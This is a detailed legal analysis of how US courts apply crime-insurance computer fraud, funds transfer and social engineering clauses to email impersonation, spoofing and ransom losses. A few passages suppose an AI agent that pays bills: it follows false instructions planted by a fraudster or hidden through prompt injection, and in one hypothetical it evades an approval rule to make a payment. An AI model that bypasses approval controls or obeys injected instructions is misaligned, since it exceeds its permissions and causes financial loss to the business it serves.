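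A policyholder has a weaker claim when the stolen money belonged to someone else. In *Door Systems v. CFC Underwriting* (2024), a hacker posed as the president of Door Systems and persuaded one of its customers to send $395,000 for goods to the wrong account. A California appeal court held that Door Systems had not alleged a "direct financial loss", according to Simpson Thacher's *California Appellate Court Rules That Email Impersonation Scheme Did Not Result In* (2024). A Texas federal court reached a similar result when thieves used RealPage's credentials to take its clients' money. Carlton Fields' *Texas Federal Court Finds No Coverage Under Crime Policy for Phishing Scheme* explains that the court read "resulting directly" as limiting the cover to RealPage's own losses.

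### The exclusions in *American Tooling*

Once American Tooling had shown that its loss fell within the cover, Travelers relied on three exclusions:

- **Exchange or purchase.** The policy excluded loss from giving up money in an exchange or purchase, whether or not it was fraudulent. Travelers said that American Tooling had paid for goods. The court replied that it had received nothing from the impostor in exchange.
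- **Authorised input.** The policy excluded loss that resulted when "a natural person" with permission to use the company's computer system entered electronic data. Travelers said that Gizinski had done exactly this.
- **False source documents.** The policy excluded loss from forged or fraudulent documents that someone used in preparing electronic data. Travelers said that the emails were such documents.

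The exclusions for authorised input and false documents both failed because the policy's definition of "electronic data" left out information that gives instructions to a computer system. The Sixth Circuit held that the bank details Gizinski typed were instructions, so they fell outside the definition. The court conceded that the definition was arguably narrower than the ordinary meaning of electronic data, but Travelers had written it, and Michigan courts read exclusions strictly against the insurer. With a more ordinary definition, the exclusion for authorised input could have defeated this claim and would threaten most claims involving a deceived clerk.

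An Illinois case shows how an exclusion can make the dispute over directness irrelevant. Hackers got into the email account of the chief financial officer of the Office of the Special Deputy Receiver, a non-profit corporation, and employees wired money in response to fraudulent messages. According to Simpson Thacher's *Illinois Court Addresses Scope Of Coverage For Losses Arising Out Of Cyber-Crime* (2025), a federal trial court held that an exclusion in one policy barred the claim, but that unresolved facts prevented a ruling on the computer fraud clause in another. *Three Courts Rulings. Wild Challenges To Your Policy Language*, a newsletter from the broker Lion Specialty, reports that the court rejected the argument that the employees' own transfers made the loss indirect. The Seventh Circuit nevertheless ruled for Hartford on the policy's wording in June 2026, according to the Illinois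 State Bar Association's *Office of the Special Deputy Receiver v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (2026).

### A fraud on an automated system

In *Interactive Communications*, the fraudsters exploited a machine, and no employee approved the transactions. The company (InComm) sold prepaid codes called "chits" through shops such as CVS and Walgreens. To redeem a chit, a customer phoned an automated system, entered a debit card number and the chit's PIN, and received the credit on the card immediately. InComm then sent the same amount to the bank that issued the card.

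Between November 2013 and May 2014, fraudsters exploited a flaw in the system by making two or more simultaneous calls about the same chit. One call loaded the card, and the other returned the chit to its unused state. The system processed 25,553 fraudulent redemptions of 1,988 chits, at a cost of $11.4 million. The lawsuit concerned the $10.7 million that went onto cards issued by Bancorp.

The trial judge refused cover for two reasons. He thought that the callers had used telephones, not a computer, and that the loss came immediately from "InComm's decision to wire the funds to Bancorp", as quoted in Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Affirms No Coverage Under Computer Fraud Provision Of Insurance Policy*. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed with the first reason, because the callers had used their phones to manipulate an automated system made up of eight computers. It did not matter whether they knew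 they were dealing with a computer.

The court nevertheless found no direct loss under Georgia law. It divided the events into four steps:

1. A caller redeems a chit twice. The card gains spending power immediately, but none of InComm's money has moved.
2. InComm sends a matching sum to an account at Bancorp, usually within 24 hours.
3. The cardholder buys something.
4. Bancorp pays the shop from InComm's money.

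InComm argued that it lost the money at step 2. The court placed the loss at step 4, which it called "the point of no return", because InComm could still prevent the loss until then. InComm had done so once, when it found $1.9 million of duplicate redemptions and blocked the cards. It did not tell Bancorp for nearly a month, and the money stayed in the account. Days or even years could pass between the false redemption and the payment to the shop, and InComm, the cardholder and Bancorp each had to act in that time.

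So the lack of an employee's approval did not make the loss direct. InComm's power to freeze the cards also counted against it, even for money it failed to save. A company without that power would have lost control of the money sooner and had a stronger claim.

The Eleventh Circuit recognised in a footnote that a fraudster might spend the false credit almost at once, before InComm had sent any money to Bancorp. The court did not consider what would follow if the fraud were that fast, because InComm had always insisted that the loss occurred at step 2.

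In *American Tooling*, the Sixth Circuit contrasted the case with *Interactive Communications*. It suggested that the Eleventh Circuit would have found a direct loss if the point of no return had been at step 2, as it was for American Tooling. That is a generous reading, because the Eleventh Circuit never said that a loss at step 2 would have been direct, and the trial judge in *Interactive Communications* had held the opposite.

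Under the proximate test, InComm would have had a much better case. Someone who loads a card with false credit will foreseeably spend it, and the payments from InComm and Bancorp followed from how the system worked.

### Foreseeable mistakes and payments under pressure

Nineteen months later, in *Principle Solutions Group, LLC v. Ironshore Indemnity, Inc.* (2019), a different panel of the Eleventh Circuit applied the same state's law and adopted the proximate test. At 9:10 one morning in July 2015, Loann Lien, the controller of Principle, a staffing company, received an email that seemed to come from a managing director. It described a secret acquisition and told her to deal only with a lawyer named Mark Leach. The supposed lawyer then sent her details of a bank in China.

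Lien and a colleague set up the transfer and approved it, but the fraud department at their bank, Wells Fargo, put it on hold. In emails, the bank warned about people impersonating executives and advised Lien to verify the request with whoever had made it. She instead asked Leach, who said he had received his instructions from the director, and she passed this on to the bank. At 11:21 Wells Fargo released the transfer, and Principle lost about $1.7 million.

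The insurer argued that the bank's hold and Lien's dealings with Leach came between the first email and the loss. Judge William Pryor, writing for the majority, held that neither broke the chain of causation. The email had told Lien that Leach would contact her. It had also told her to deal with nobody else, which showed that the fraudsters expected obstacles and had planned how to get around them. The bank's hold did not cause the loss, because the money would have gone without it.

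Judge Gerald Tjoflat accepted the proximate cause test but thought that a jury should apply it. He listed eleven steps between the email and the loss and argued that Lien's response to the bank's warning, rather than the email, had released the money. He objected that, under the majority's approach, the policy would cover any loss traceable to a fraudulent instruction, however many warnings the victim had ignored, and the word "directly" would be meaningless.

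His objection is strongest when an employee disregards a specific warning. But if every failed warning broke the chain of causation, a company could lose its cover because its bank had tried to protect it. The majority also reasoned from the policy, which insured against fraudulent instructions. Such instructions work only if an employee carelessly obeys them, so the carelessness is part of the insured risk.

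Simpson Thacher's *Eleventh Circuit Rules That Crime Policy Covers Email Phishing Scheme Resulting In* (2019) points out that *Principle Solutions* conflicts with *Interactive Communications*. *Principle Solutions* carries more weight because the court published it. Covington's *Federal Courts of Appeals Clarify Scope of Computer Fraud Coverage* (2018) reports that the Second Circuit had also applied a proximate-cause test in *Medidata*, under New York law.

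Indiana's Supreme Court combined the tests in *G&G Oil*, where a company paid a ransom to unlock its computers. The loss had to result "immediately or proximately without significant deviation" from the use of a computer, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' (2021) digest of the case. The trial court had held that the company's voluntary payment broke the chain of causation. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the attack had shut down the business, which would probably have lost more without its files. The ransom was therefore nearly an immediate result of the attack.

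This goes further than the email cases, because G&G Oil had time to take advice before it paid. But the court's reasoning depends on the pressure the company was under, and a deceived clerk is under no comparable pressure. The company had also declined hacking and virus cover in another part of its policy, but the judges read the crime section separately, according to the opinion on FindLaw.

### Carelessness before the fraud

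An employee's mistake can also come before the fraud and make it possible. The State Bank of Bellingham, a Minnesota bank with five employees, required two of them to make each wire transfer, using separate passwords and physical tokens. On October 27, 2011, one employee, Sharon Kirchberg, completed a transfer using both sets of credentials. She then left the computer running overnight with both tokens in it. A thief used malware on the machine to make two transfers to banks in Poland. An intermediary bank reversed one, but Bellingham lost $485,000.

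In *State Bank of Bellingham v. BancInsure, Inc* (2016), a thief, not an employee, made the fraudulent transfers. The bank's policy covered fraudulent entries in its computer system, but the insurer relied on exclusions for loss caused by employees, theft of confidential information and certain computer failures. The Eighth Circuit applied Minnesota's concurrent-causation doctrine, under which an insurer must pay for a loss with both covered and excluded causes if the covered one was the "overriding cause". The court held that the theft was the overriding cause and upheld an award of $620,187.36, including interest.

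The judges contrasted the theft with an earlier case about a badly built house. Water was certain to get into the house in Minnesota's climate, so the bad construction was the overriding cause of the damage. They reasoned that a theft was not a "foreseeable and natural consequence" of careless computer security. It is hard to accept that the theft was not foreseeable, since the bank required two tokens precisely to prevent such thefts. The court also said that the theft was not inevitable, which is a sounder reason for distinguishing the two cases.

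The insurer could have avoided the doctrine by drafting its exclusions more clearly. Two of them applied to loss resulting "directly or indirectly" from the excluded cause, but the Eighth Circuit held that "indirectly" was not specific enough. The court's example of specific enough wording was an exclusion that applies regardless of any other cause that contributes to the loss.

| Decision | Test | Steps between fraud and loss | Who took them | Result |
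|---|---|---|---|---|
| *State Bank of Bellingham* (2016) | Overriding cause | None; the carelessness came before the theft | Nobody | Covered |
| *Interactive Communications* (2018) | Immediate | Transfer to Bancorp, card purchase, payment to shop | InComm, cardholder, Bancorp | Not covered |
| *American Tooling* (2018) | Direct under either test | Checking progress, choosing invoices, entering and approving payments | American Tooling's employees | Covered |
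| *Principle Solutions* (2019) | Proximate | Contact with false lawyer, approval, bank's hold and release | Principle's employees, fraudsters, Wells Fargo | Covered |
| *G&G Oil* (2021) | Immediate or proximate | Taking advice, negotiating, paying ransom | G&G Oil | Direct, but sent back on whether there was fraud |

### Removing the human step

If an AI agent had handled American Tooling's bills, no person would have approved the payments. Under the immediate test, this would weaken the insurer's argument that a human decision caused the loss. The company could argue that the false email led directly to the payment, with only a machine in between.

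The insurer could still point out that the dictionary definitions courts quote refer to an intervening "agency" or "intermediary", neither of which has to be human. An agent that checks the supplier's progress, selects an invoice and submits the payment performs every step on O'Meara's list. A court would have to decide whether to treat these steps as a series of intervening acts or as the operation of a single machine. The single-machine view is easier to defend for software that follows a fixed script than for an agent that chooses its own steps.

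An agent might also complete these steps in seconds, which would help the company under the immediate test because the Eleventh Circuit relied partly on delay. Speed would not help if the money then stayed in an account from which the company could recall it. As in *Interactive Communications*, the loss would occur only when the company could no longer stop the payment, and other people might have to act before then.

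Under the proximate test, replacing the clerk with an agent should change little. A fraudster who plants false instructions for an agent expects it to follow them, just as one who writes to a clerk expects her to pay. The insurer would have its strongest argument against cover if the loss went well beyond the fraudster's plan. For example, if an agent responded to a false instruction to redirect one payment by closing the accounts of forty other suppliers, the resulting losses might not be foreseeable.

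Both tests apply only if the insured event has happened. In version C, where the agent evades an approval rule and pays a genuine supplier, no fraudster is involved. The payment may follow instantly from the agent's use of a computer, but a computer fraud clause also requires a fraud.

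## Unauthorised access versus false information from an authorised user

Some computer fraud clauses apply only if somebody fraudulently entered data into the company's computer system, or fraudulently changed data or a program already in it. This wording plainly covers an outsider who breaks in and changes the payment records. It is less clear whether it covers a customer or employee who has permission to use the system and knowingly enters false information.

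### False bills from permitted users

Universal American sold health plans under Medicare, the US government's health programme for older people. Doctors and clinics billed it for treating members, and its software approved and paid many of the bills without manual review, according to Rivkin Radler's *Computer Systems Fraud Rider Covers Hackers, Not Authorized Users’ Fraudulent Activity* (2012). Universal lost more than $18 million paying for treatment that members never received.

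The company claimed under a rider (an amendment) to its crime policy. The rider covered loss resulting directly from a "fraudulent entry" of electronic data or a computer program into the company's system, or from a fraudulent change to either. The parties disagreed about the word "entry", which can mean the act of putting something in or the thing put in.

In May 2015, the two sides in *Universal American Corp. v. National Union Fire Insurance Company of Pittsburgh, PA* (2015) argued over the meaning of "fraudulent entry" before the New York Court of Appeals, according to the court's transcript. Universal's lawyer, Richard Dolan, said that an "entry" in a diary is what the diarist has written. He argued that a bill is fraudulent only because of its content, so a "fraudulent entry" must be an entry with false content. The insurer's lawyer, Barbara Lukeman, replied that "fraudulent" described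 the act of entering, and that these doctors had permission to enter.

The court, New York's highest, ruled for the insurer. It held, in an opinion by Judge Jenny Rivera, that the rider unambiguously covered unauthorised access and did not cover "fraudulent content submitted to the computer system by authorized users". New York Appellate Digest's *Unambiguous Language in Rider Covered Loss Caused by Hackers Gaining Unauthorized Access* quotes her reasons. The word "fraudulent" came before "entry" and "change", not before "electronic data". One dictionary meaning of "entry" is the right to enter. The rider's headings referred to computer systems. The rider also excluded losses from fraudulent documents that someone keyed in by hand, and Rivera thought this exclusion would make no sense if the parties had meant to cover false content.

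The argument from the exclusion is weak. An exclusion normally removes something that the policy would otherwise cover. If the rider never covered false content, it had no need to exclude false documents, so the exclusion arguably supports Universal. Lukeman had a better argument from the words "or computer program". A program can't be false in the way a bill can, so a "fraudulent entry" of a program must refer to how someone entered it.

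At the hearing, the judges also asked what the insurer could have meant to sell. Universal had paid a premium of $170,500 for a limit of $10 million. Judge Eugene Pigott did not see why a false bill that arrived by post should become an insured computer fraud when someone typed it in. Dolan accepted that his reading had this result. He pointed out that the standard wording dated from 1983, though Universal had bought the policy in 2008.

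The label "authorised users" did not fit everyone who had billed Universal. Lukeman conceded that the policy would cover a "phony doctor" who got into the system without permission, but she said the billers were genuine doctors. The trial court had found that some billers used provider numbers issued to fictitious providers or taken from real ones. By Lukeman's reasoning, the insurer should arguably have paid for those bills.

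Courts elsewhere need not follow the decision, because it interprets New York law. The Ninth Circuit, applying California law in *Cachet*, found the same words ambiguous.

### The false sender in *Medidata*

Medidata provides online services for clinical trials. In the summer of 2014 it told its finance staff that it might buy another company and to be ready to help with urgent transactions. On September 16, Alicia Evans, who processed travel expenses, received an email showing the name, address and photograph of Medidata's president. The email told her to help a lawyer, Michael Meyer, with a confidential acquisition.

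A man calling himself Meyer phoned that day and demanded a wire transfer. Evans told him she needed an email from the president and the approval of two colleagues, Ho Chin and Josh Schwartz. All three then received an email, apparently from the president, asking them to make the payment. Evans entered the bank details Meyer had given her, Chin and Schwartz approved the transfer on the bank's website, and Medidata lost $4,770,226. When Meyer asked for a second payment two days later, Chin noticed a suspicious address in the "Reply To" field. Evans wrote separately to the president, who had requested neither payment.

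The deception relied on how email identifies its sender. Carter (2017), in *Medidata Solutions, Inc. v. Federal Insurance Co*, compares an email to a letter in an envelope, each with its own return address. The fraudster's real address was on the envelope, which the recipients did not see, but code in the message put the president's address on the letter. Medidata used Gmail, which matched that address to its list of contacts and added the president's name and picture.

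Medidata's policy with Federal Insurance covered a "fraudulently induced transfer" of money resulting from a "computer violation", which included fraudulently entering data into a computer system and fraudulently changing "data elements or program logic". Because the policy covered induced transfers, Federal could not easily argue that the approval of the transfer by Medidata's employees alone took the loss outside the computer fraud cover.

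Federal argued that there had been no computer violation. Medidata's inbox accepted emails from anyone, so this email's entry "was authorized". Federal also argued that the fraudster had changed nothing, because Gmail had added the president's details in the normal way. It relied on *Universal American*, but Carter, the trial judge, thought that Federal read the decision too broadly. On Federal's reading, the policy would apply only if a thief hacked into the company's system and made the bank transfer himself.

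The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, agreed with Carter in July 2018 and upheld an award of $5,841,787.37, including interest. It found a fraudulent entry of data because the fraudster had introduced the spoofing code into the email system, and a change to a data element because the code had altered how the system displayed the sender. The judges said Universal American's computers were incidental to the fraud because the company could have processed the same false bills on paper. Medidata's email system, by contrast, "itself was compromised", and they considered this a violation of the system's integrity through dishonest access.

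The Second Circuit noted that New York courts generally treat "direct loss" as meaning proximate cause. The emails had started a chain of events that "unfolded rapidly", and the employees sent the money the same day. The court rejected Federal's argument that the employees' decisions came between the emails and the loss. It said that New York's rule about intervening actors was not so strict, and that the employees' actions did not break the chain because they believed they were acting for the president.

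The reasoning about access is open to doubt. Anybody could write to Evans, so the fraudster did not need a false address to reach her inbox. The forgery made the message convincing after it arrived. The finding about a changed data element fits the policy better, since the system displayed false information about the sender, though Gmail was working as designed. The Second Circuit's decision in *Medidata Solutions Inc. v. Federal Insurance Company* (2018) also has limited authority because it is a summary order, a short ruling that, according to the notice at the top, has no precedential effect.

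### If the email had only contained a lie

Suppose the fraudster had written to Evans from an ordinary account and signed the president's name. The fraudster would still have dishonestly entered data into Medidata's system, but the system would have shown the sender's true address, and only the text of the email would have been false. That would be much closer to submitting a false medical bill, and Medidata's claim under its computer fraud clause would probably have failed.

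*Universal American* and *Medidata* are easiest to reconcile if the cover applies when someone falsifies the information a system uses to identify a user, but not when a correctly identified user lies about something else. This also explains why Lukeman conceded the case of the phony doctor. No court has stated the rule in this form. On that approach, the result would depend on how the fraudster posed as the president:

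| Method | What the email system shows | Likely result under Medidata's computer fraud clause |
|---|---|---|
| Forging the "From" field | The president's address, falsely | Covered, as in *Medidata* |
| Registering a similar-looking domain | The fraudster's own address | Probably not covered |
| Signing the president's name on an email from an unrelated account | The fraudster's own address | Probably not covered |
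| Breaking into the president's mailbox | The president's address, with an intruder using it | Covered, because of the break-in |

A break-in to another company's system may not count as unauthorised access to the insured's. In *Taylor & Lieberman*, a fraudster had taken over a client's email account, but the Ninth Circuit held that merely sending emails to the accounting firm was not an unauthorised entry into the firm's system.

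Carter also found that the funds transfer fraud clause in Medidata's policy covered the loss, because the fraudster had obtained the employees' consent by a trick. That argument doesn't depend on forged computer code, so it could succeed even if the email contained only a lie. The Second Circuit did not rule on it, and other federal appeals courts have rejected similar arguments.

In version A of the $400,000 loss, where the fraudster posed as a supplier, the same distinction could change how much the company recovers, even though the clerk would be equally deceived either way. If its computer fraud cover used Medidata's wording, the company could recover $350,000 for an email with a forged "From" field, but probably only $100,000, from its deception cover, for one sent from a similar-looking domain.

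Crime insurers have long defined cover by the thief's method. Under the Travelers form, for example, taking money from a locked safe counts as safe burglary only if the burglar leaves "marks of forcible entry" on the outside. An insurer can reasonably limit computer cover by the fraudster's technique in a similar way, even if the limit may seem arbitrary, provided the wording is clear enough.

### The exclusion for entry by an authorised person

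An insurer can also sell computer fraud cover in broad terms and then exclude losses that involve authorised users. The Travelers form has an exclusion that applies when "a natural person" with permission to use the company's computer system entered electronic data and the loss resulted "directly or indirectly" from that entry. This exclusion can defeat a computer fraud claim even if the authorised person was honest, but it does not apply to employee theft or funds transfer fraud cover.

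Aqua Star, a seafood importer, lost $713,890 in this way. In the summer of 2013 a hacker got into the computer system of its Chinese shrimp supplier, Longwei, and monitored the two companies' emails. The hacker then emailed Aqua Star new bank details from addresses that looked like Longwei's, including one with the number 1 in place of a lower-case "l". Aqua Star's treasury manager, Angela Tchobanenko, entered the details in a spreadsheet. She printed the spreadsheet for the managers who approved payments and used it to prepare the transfers.

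In *Aqua Star (USA) Corp v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America*, Lasnik (2016) ruled for the insurer. He assumed that computer fraud had caused the loss, but found that Tchobanenko's use of the spreadsheet was an indirect cause, which was enough for the exclusion to apply. Aqua Star argued that the exclusion was meant for frauds by authorised users, such as a dishonest employee, but Lasnik replied that the wording was not limited to such frauds.

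Aqua Star also argued that saving the account number in a spreadsheet was no different from writing it on a sticky note. Lasnik accepted that the exclusion might not apply if the number had been written on a sticky note. Cover for $713,890 could therefore depend on where an employee writes down a number. This is odd, but it follows from the words "directly or indirectly", which make any authorised entry that contributes to the loss relevant to the exclusion.

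The Ninth Circuit upheld the ruling under Washington law in April 2018, in *Aqua Star (USA) Corp. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America*. It said that the employees' conduct fitted "squarely within the Exclusion". Washington has a rule that can preserve cover when a covered cause sets off an excluded one, but the court held that the rule requires at least two separate perils. It found only one, the computer fraud, and would not let Aqua Star avoid the exclusion by describing the same event differently.

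Aqua Star had conceded that the bank details were "electronic data". Three months later, American Tooling defeated a similar exclusion on that point. Where the exclusion applies, computer fraud cover mainly protects a company against intruders who move the money themselves, even if a court reads "fraudulently cause a transfer" as broadly as possible.

Some policies instead exclude losses caused by unauthorised access. Carlton Fields' *Federal Court Rules “Unauthorized Network Access Exclusion” Precludes Coverage for $1.3M Payment* describes a claim by CFAS, a company that managed payments for construction projects. CFAS sent $1.3 million in response to an email from a hacker posing as a business partner. A Pennsylvania federal court held that the exclusion for unauthorised network access in CFAS's Federal Insurance policy barred the claim. Evidence of unauthorised access that would support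 a claim under a clause like Medidata's can therefore count against a claim under a policy with this exclusion.

### *Van Buren* and closed gates

Criminal courts have faced a similar problem. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to "exceed authorized access". The Congressional Research Service explains that Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had permission to search a licence plate database "only for law enforcement purposes". He searched it for a man who turned out to be part of an FBI sting.

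In June 2021 the US Supreme Court overturned Van Buren's conviction by six votes to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from files, folders or other areas of the computer that are off limits to them. Van Buren was allowed to open the database, so he had not exceeded his access, even though he used the database for a forbidden purpose.

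The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" test. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, explains that the test treats the crime as a kind of trespass, in which the offender gets past a closed gate. In one footnote, the Court connected authorisation with authentication, such as a password check. In another, it left open whether a contract or policy can also close a gate. Kerr favours the authentication test but accepts that the Court did not adopt it outright.

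Like *Universal American*, *Van Buren* distinguishes permission to enter a system from what the user does inside it. No court appears to have relied on *Van Buren* to decide an insurance dispute, although Clark Hill's *Computer Fraud U.S. Supreme Court Rules There Must Be Unauthorized Access* connected it with claims by companies tricked by fraudsters into making payments.

There are good reasons not to apply the test directly to insurance. The Court was interpreting a statutory definition, and feared that the government's reading would turn "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens" into criminals. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* reports that the Court also objected to making guilt depend on whether an employer had phrased a rule as a limit on "use" or on "access". Neither concern has much force in insurance, because coverage disputes carry no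 criminal penalty and the amount payable is supposed to depend on the wording. Courts also resolve doubts about a policy in the policyholder's favour. They might therefore read "unauthorised access" broadly in a promise to pay and narrowly in an exclusion, which a single borrowed definition would not allow.

### Misused passwords, stolen passwords and hidden commands

A payroll clerk who logs in with her own password and pays a friend has authorised access under both *Van Buren* and *Universal American*. Her employer would normally claim under its employee theft cover, and the Travelers form expressly excludes employee dishonesty from computer fraud cover. A customer who misuses a valid login is harder to place under either cover, because he is neither an intruder nor an employee.

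Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *Van Buren*, argued that permission has limits: a valet may park a customer's car but may not "take it for a joyride", as The Daily Wire's *Historic 6-3 Supreme Court Decision Narrows Anti-Hacking Law* quotes him. Simpson Thacher's *Deeming Cyber Policy Ambiguous, New Mexico Appellate Court Rules That Policyholder Is* (2025) describes a cyber policy whose wording fits his view, because it defined a security breach as a failure to prevent "unauthorized access *or use*" (emphasis added). Under that wording, a customer who gives false information through authorised access is arguably making unauthorised use of the system. The parties in that case agreed that there had been a breach, so the dispute did not depend on the difference between access and use.

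Someone who steals a password is still an intruder, because the company gave permission to a particular person and used the password only to recognise her. The case is harder when an employee gives her password to a caller who falsely claims to be from technical support. Insurers argue that a company authorises a payment even when a lie induced it. If consent obtained by a lie also counted for access, the caller would be an authorised user, and cover for hacking would not apply to a common way of getting into a system. An insurer could answer that the employee had authority to make payments but not to give strangers access. That answer fails if an administrator whose job is to create accounts creates one for an impostor.

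Text can also change what a program does without altering its code. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types a database command into a box that any visitor to a website is allowed to use, such as the one for a customer's surname. A badly designed site passes the text to its database, which carries out the command and may release or change records that the visitor had no right to access.

*Universal American* does not settle this case, because a command is neither true nor false and so is not obviously "fraudulent content". The better view is that the attacker has gained unauthorised access, since the command opens parts of the system that were closed to him. The trial court in *Universal American* gave this view some support by saying that the rider covered "unauthorized data", such as a virus, as well as unauthorised users.

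The result is less certain if the text creates no new access and only changes how the program uses the access it already has, as prompt injection can do to an AI agent. Medidata's policy covered changes to "program logic", which could mean the written code or the way the program reaches its decisions. The Second Circuit did not have to decide which, because it relied on the change to a data element. The Travelers form defines a computer virus as unauthorised instructions, "programmatic or otherwise", which could include instructions in plain English. But the instructions must also spread themselves through the system, and the cover that uses this definition pays only to restore damaged programs and data, not to replace stolen money.

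## Separate, lower-limit cover for deception

Courts disagree on whether a deceived employee's payment is authorised, but insurers can write a policy in which the answer makes little difference. Such a policy covers deception losses in a separate insuring agreement with a small limit and excludes them from the agreements with larger limits. A company that pays a fraudster usually collects the small limit, and any lawsuit is about whether it can collect under a larger one.

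Mississippi Silicon already had a separate $100,000 limit for social engineering in 2017, but the court decided the case on the wording of the larger cover. More recent disputes have concerned the deception cover itself and the exclusions that go with it.

### *Blue Compass* and the matching exclusion

In February 2022, SPD Construction was building a sales and service centre for Blue Compass, a recreational vehicle dealer. Blue Compass received an email, apparently from SPD, with new bank details. It updated its records and later used the new details to pay one of SPD's regular invoices, for $1,251,068.34. The money went to a fraudster. The facts are the same as in version A, except that the invoice was larger.

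Blue Compass had a crime policy from Twin City Fire Insurance Company. Under the policy, deception fraud meant "the intentional misleading of a person" by an impostor who wanted the insured to hand over money. The impostor had to pose as an employee, an owner or one of several business contacts, including a vendor. The dispute did not raise the question of whether software could be "a person". Like the specimen policy, this policy had limits of $100,000 for deception and $2,000,000 for computer and funds transfer fraud. Under an exclusion, only the deception cover applied to losses resulting "directly or indirectly" from deception fraud.

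Twin City paid $100,000. The larger cover, after its $50,000 retention, could have paid about $1.2 million.

Because the exclusion and the deception cover shared a definition, Blue Compass could avoid the exclusion only by showing that it had not suffered deception fraud, so it argued that SPD was not a vendor. The policy defined a vendor as a business that sells "goods or services" to the insured. Blue Compass said that a service is work with an intangible result, whereas SPD's work produced a building. *Merriam-Webster's Collegiate Dictionary* supported this with a definition of service as useful labour "that does not produce a tangible commodity".

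*Coverage For RV Dealer's $1.2M Fraud Loss Limited To $100K* (Patti, 2025) reported that a federal trial court in Texas dismissed the claim in July 2025. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on June 5, 2026, in an unpublished opinion. The judges accepted that some dictionary definitions supported Blue Compass, but said its interpretation did not fit ordinary usage. The Texas Supreme Court had given "services" a broad meaning, including almost any act performed for another under an agreement. The judges concluded the policy was unambiguous, so the rule that favours a policyholder's reasonable reading did not apply.

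The result is hard to fault, because "goods or services" in a business contract ordinarily means whatever a supplier sells, and few people would think that a builder sells neither. The reasoning is odd, though, because the court found a meaning in the dictionary and then treated it as unreasonable. Blue Compass also argued that SPD was selling real property, but the court refused to consider this because the company had barely raised it in the trial court. Another policyholder could still make that argument.

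The Fifth Circuit did not have to decide whether Blue Compass had authorised the payment or whether the email had directly caused the loss. If the specimen policy contains the same exclusion, the company in version A can recover only under its deception cover, even if a court would otherwise follow *Ernst & Haas*.

### Dividing one fraud into two

SJ Computers tried to claim under a larger limit by treating an email break-in as separate from the deception that followed it. In March 2021 a fraudster sent the company false invoices that seemed to come from an existing supplier, ERI Direct. The fraudster then broke into the purchasing manager's email account and forwarded the invoices to the chief executive. The chief executive phoned ERI Direct to check the new bank details and left a message. When nobody had called back by the payment deadline, he wired $593,555.

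The company's policy with Travelers had a limit of $100,000 for social engineering fraud and $1,000,000 for computer fraud. SJ Computers first claimed only for social engineering. It later asked for the larger limit, but the policy had three provisions in the way:

- The definition of computer fraud left out any entry of data that an employee made in reliance on a fraudulent instruction.
- The definition also left out social engineering fraud, and the social engineering cover in turn excluded computer fraud.
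- An exclusion removed losses from fraudulent instructions that someone used as source documents for sending further instructions. It did not apply to the social engineering cover.

Two covers that exclude each other could leave a company with no cover for a loss that met both definitions. The Travelers wording avoids this by defining computer fraud to exclude social engineering fraud. A company whose loss counts as social engineering fraud can therefore still claim under the smaller cover, but not the larger one.

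In *SJ Computers, LLC v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America* (2022), Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed the claim. SJ Computers conceded that the chief executive's payment was not computer fraud. It argued that the fraudster's use of the purchasing manager's account was a separate fraud, committed by an outsider who had not relied on anyone's instruction. Schiltz doubted that one fraud could be split in two. Even if it could, he wrote, the company "did not suffer a penny of financial loss" when the fraudster sent the emails. The loss came from the chief executive's decision to pay, which he might not have made if ERI Direct had answered the phone.

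This is close to the immediate test for direct loss, and a court using the proximate test would probably give the unanswered phone call much less weight. Schiltz acknowledged that Minnesota courts sometimes read "direct" broadly. They had once treated a loss as a direct result of a windstorm because the storm began the chain of events. But he thought the word had to be read in the context of the whole policy, and this policy "bends over backwards" to classify such frauds as social engineering.

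Schiltz distinguished *American Tooling*, *Ernst & Haas* and *Mississippi Silicon* on the ground that none of them analysed a policy with both kinds of cover. That is inaccurate for *Mississippi Silicon*, where the policy had both. His stronger point was that the Travelers policy expressly made the two covers mutually exclusive. Judges may read computer fraud cover broadly to avoid leaving a deceived company with nothing, but that concern is weaker when the policy separately covers this kind of fraud up to a lower limit.

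### An exclusion wider than the cover

In *Blue Compass*, the policy excluded deception losses from one part of the cover, but the company could recover something under another part. If an exclusion is wider than the separate deception cover, some losses are not covered at all. This happened to the Office of the Special Deputy Receiver (OSD), which administers the estates of failed insurance companies in Illinois.

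Around June 17, 2021, fraudsters sent OSD's chief financial officer to a false login page and obtained his email password. According to *Brief and Required Short Appendix of Appellant*, which Gail and Walling (2025) wrote for OSD, the fraudsters changed his inbox rules so that they could read and divert messages before he saw them. Writing from his account, they told the controller and assistant controller to wire money for new investments and answered the staff's questions about the transfers. OSD made eight transfers in three weeks.

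According to Gail and Walling, OSD wired $6,849,228 and recovered $2,870,500 from its bank, which left it $3,978,728 short. Some reports cite the amount sent and others the amount not recovered. Bloomberg Law's *Illinois Receiver Loses Bid to Revive Phishing Coverage Dispute* (2026) refers to a "nearly $7 million fraudulent transfer", while Carlton Fields' *Seventh Circuit Finds That Fraudulent, Hacker-Directed Employee Transfers Not Covered* puts the loss in dispute at $4 million.

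OSD's policy with Hartford was a financial institution bond, a form of crime insurance for financial companies. Rider 13, one of two riders that mattered, covered loss resulting directly from a fraudulent entry or change of data in OSD's computer system. Unlike the fraudster in *Medidata*, who only forged a sender's address, these fraudsters had broken into the system and altered its settings. OSD therefore had a strong argument that Rider 13 applied, although Hartford disputed it.

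Brown and Mirilovic (2026), in *Brief and Supplemental Appendix of Defendant-Appellee Hartford Fire Insurance Company*, explain that Rider 17 covered email fraud up to $250,000, but only if the false email seemed to come from a customer or someone acting for one, and OSD had carried out certain checks on transfers over $50,000. The rider also excluded every other loss from a transfer OSD made "in good faith" and "in reliance upon a fraudulent instruction sent to" it by email. This exclusion applied to the whole bond, including Rider 13.

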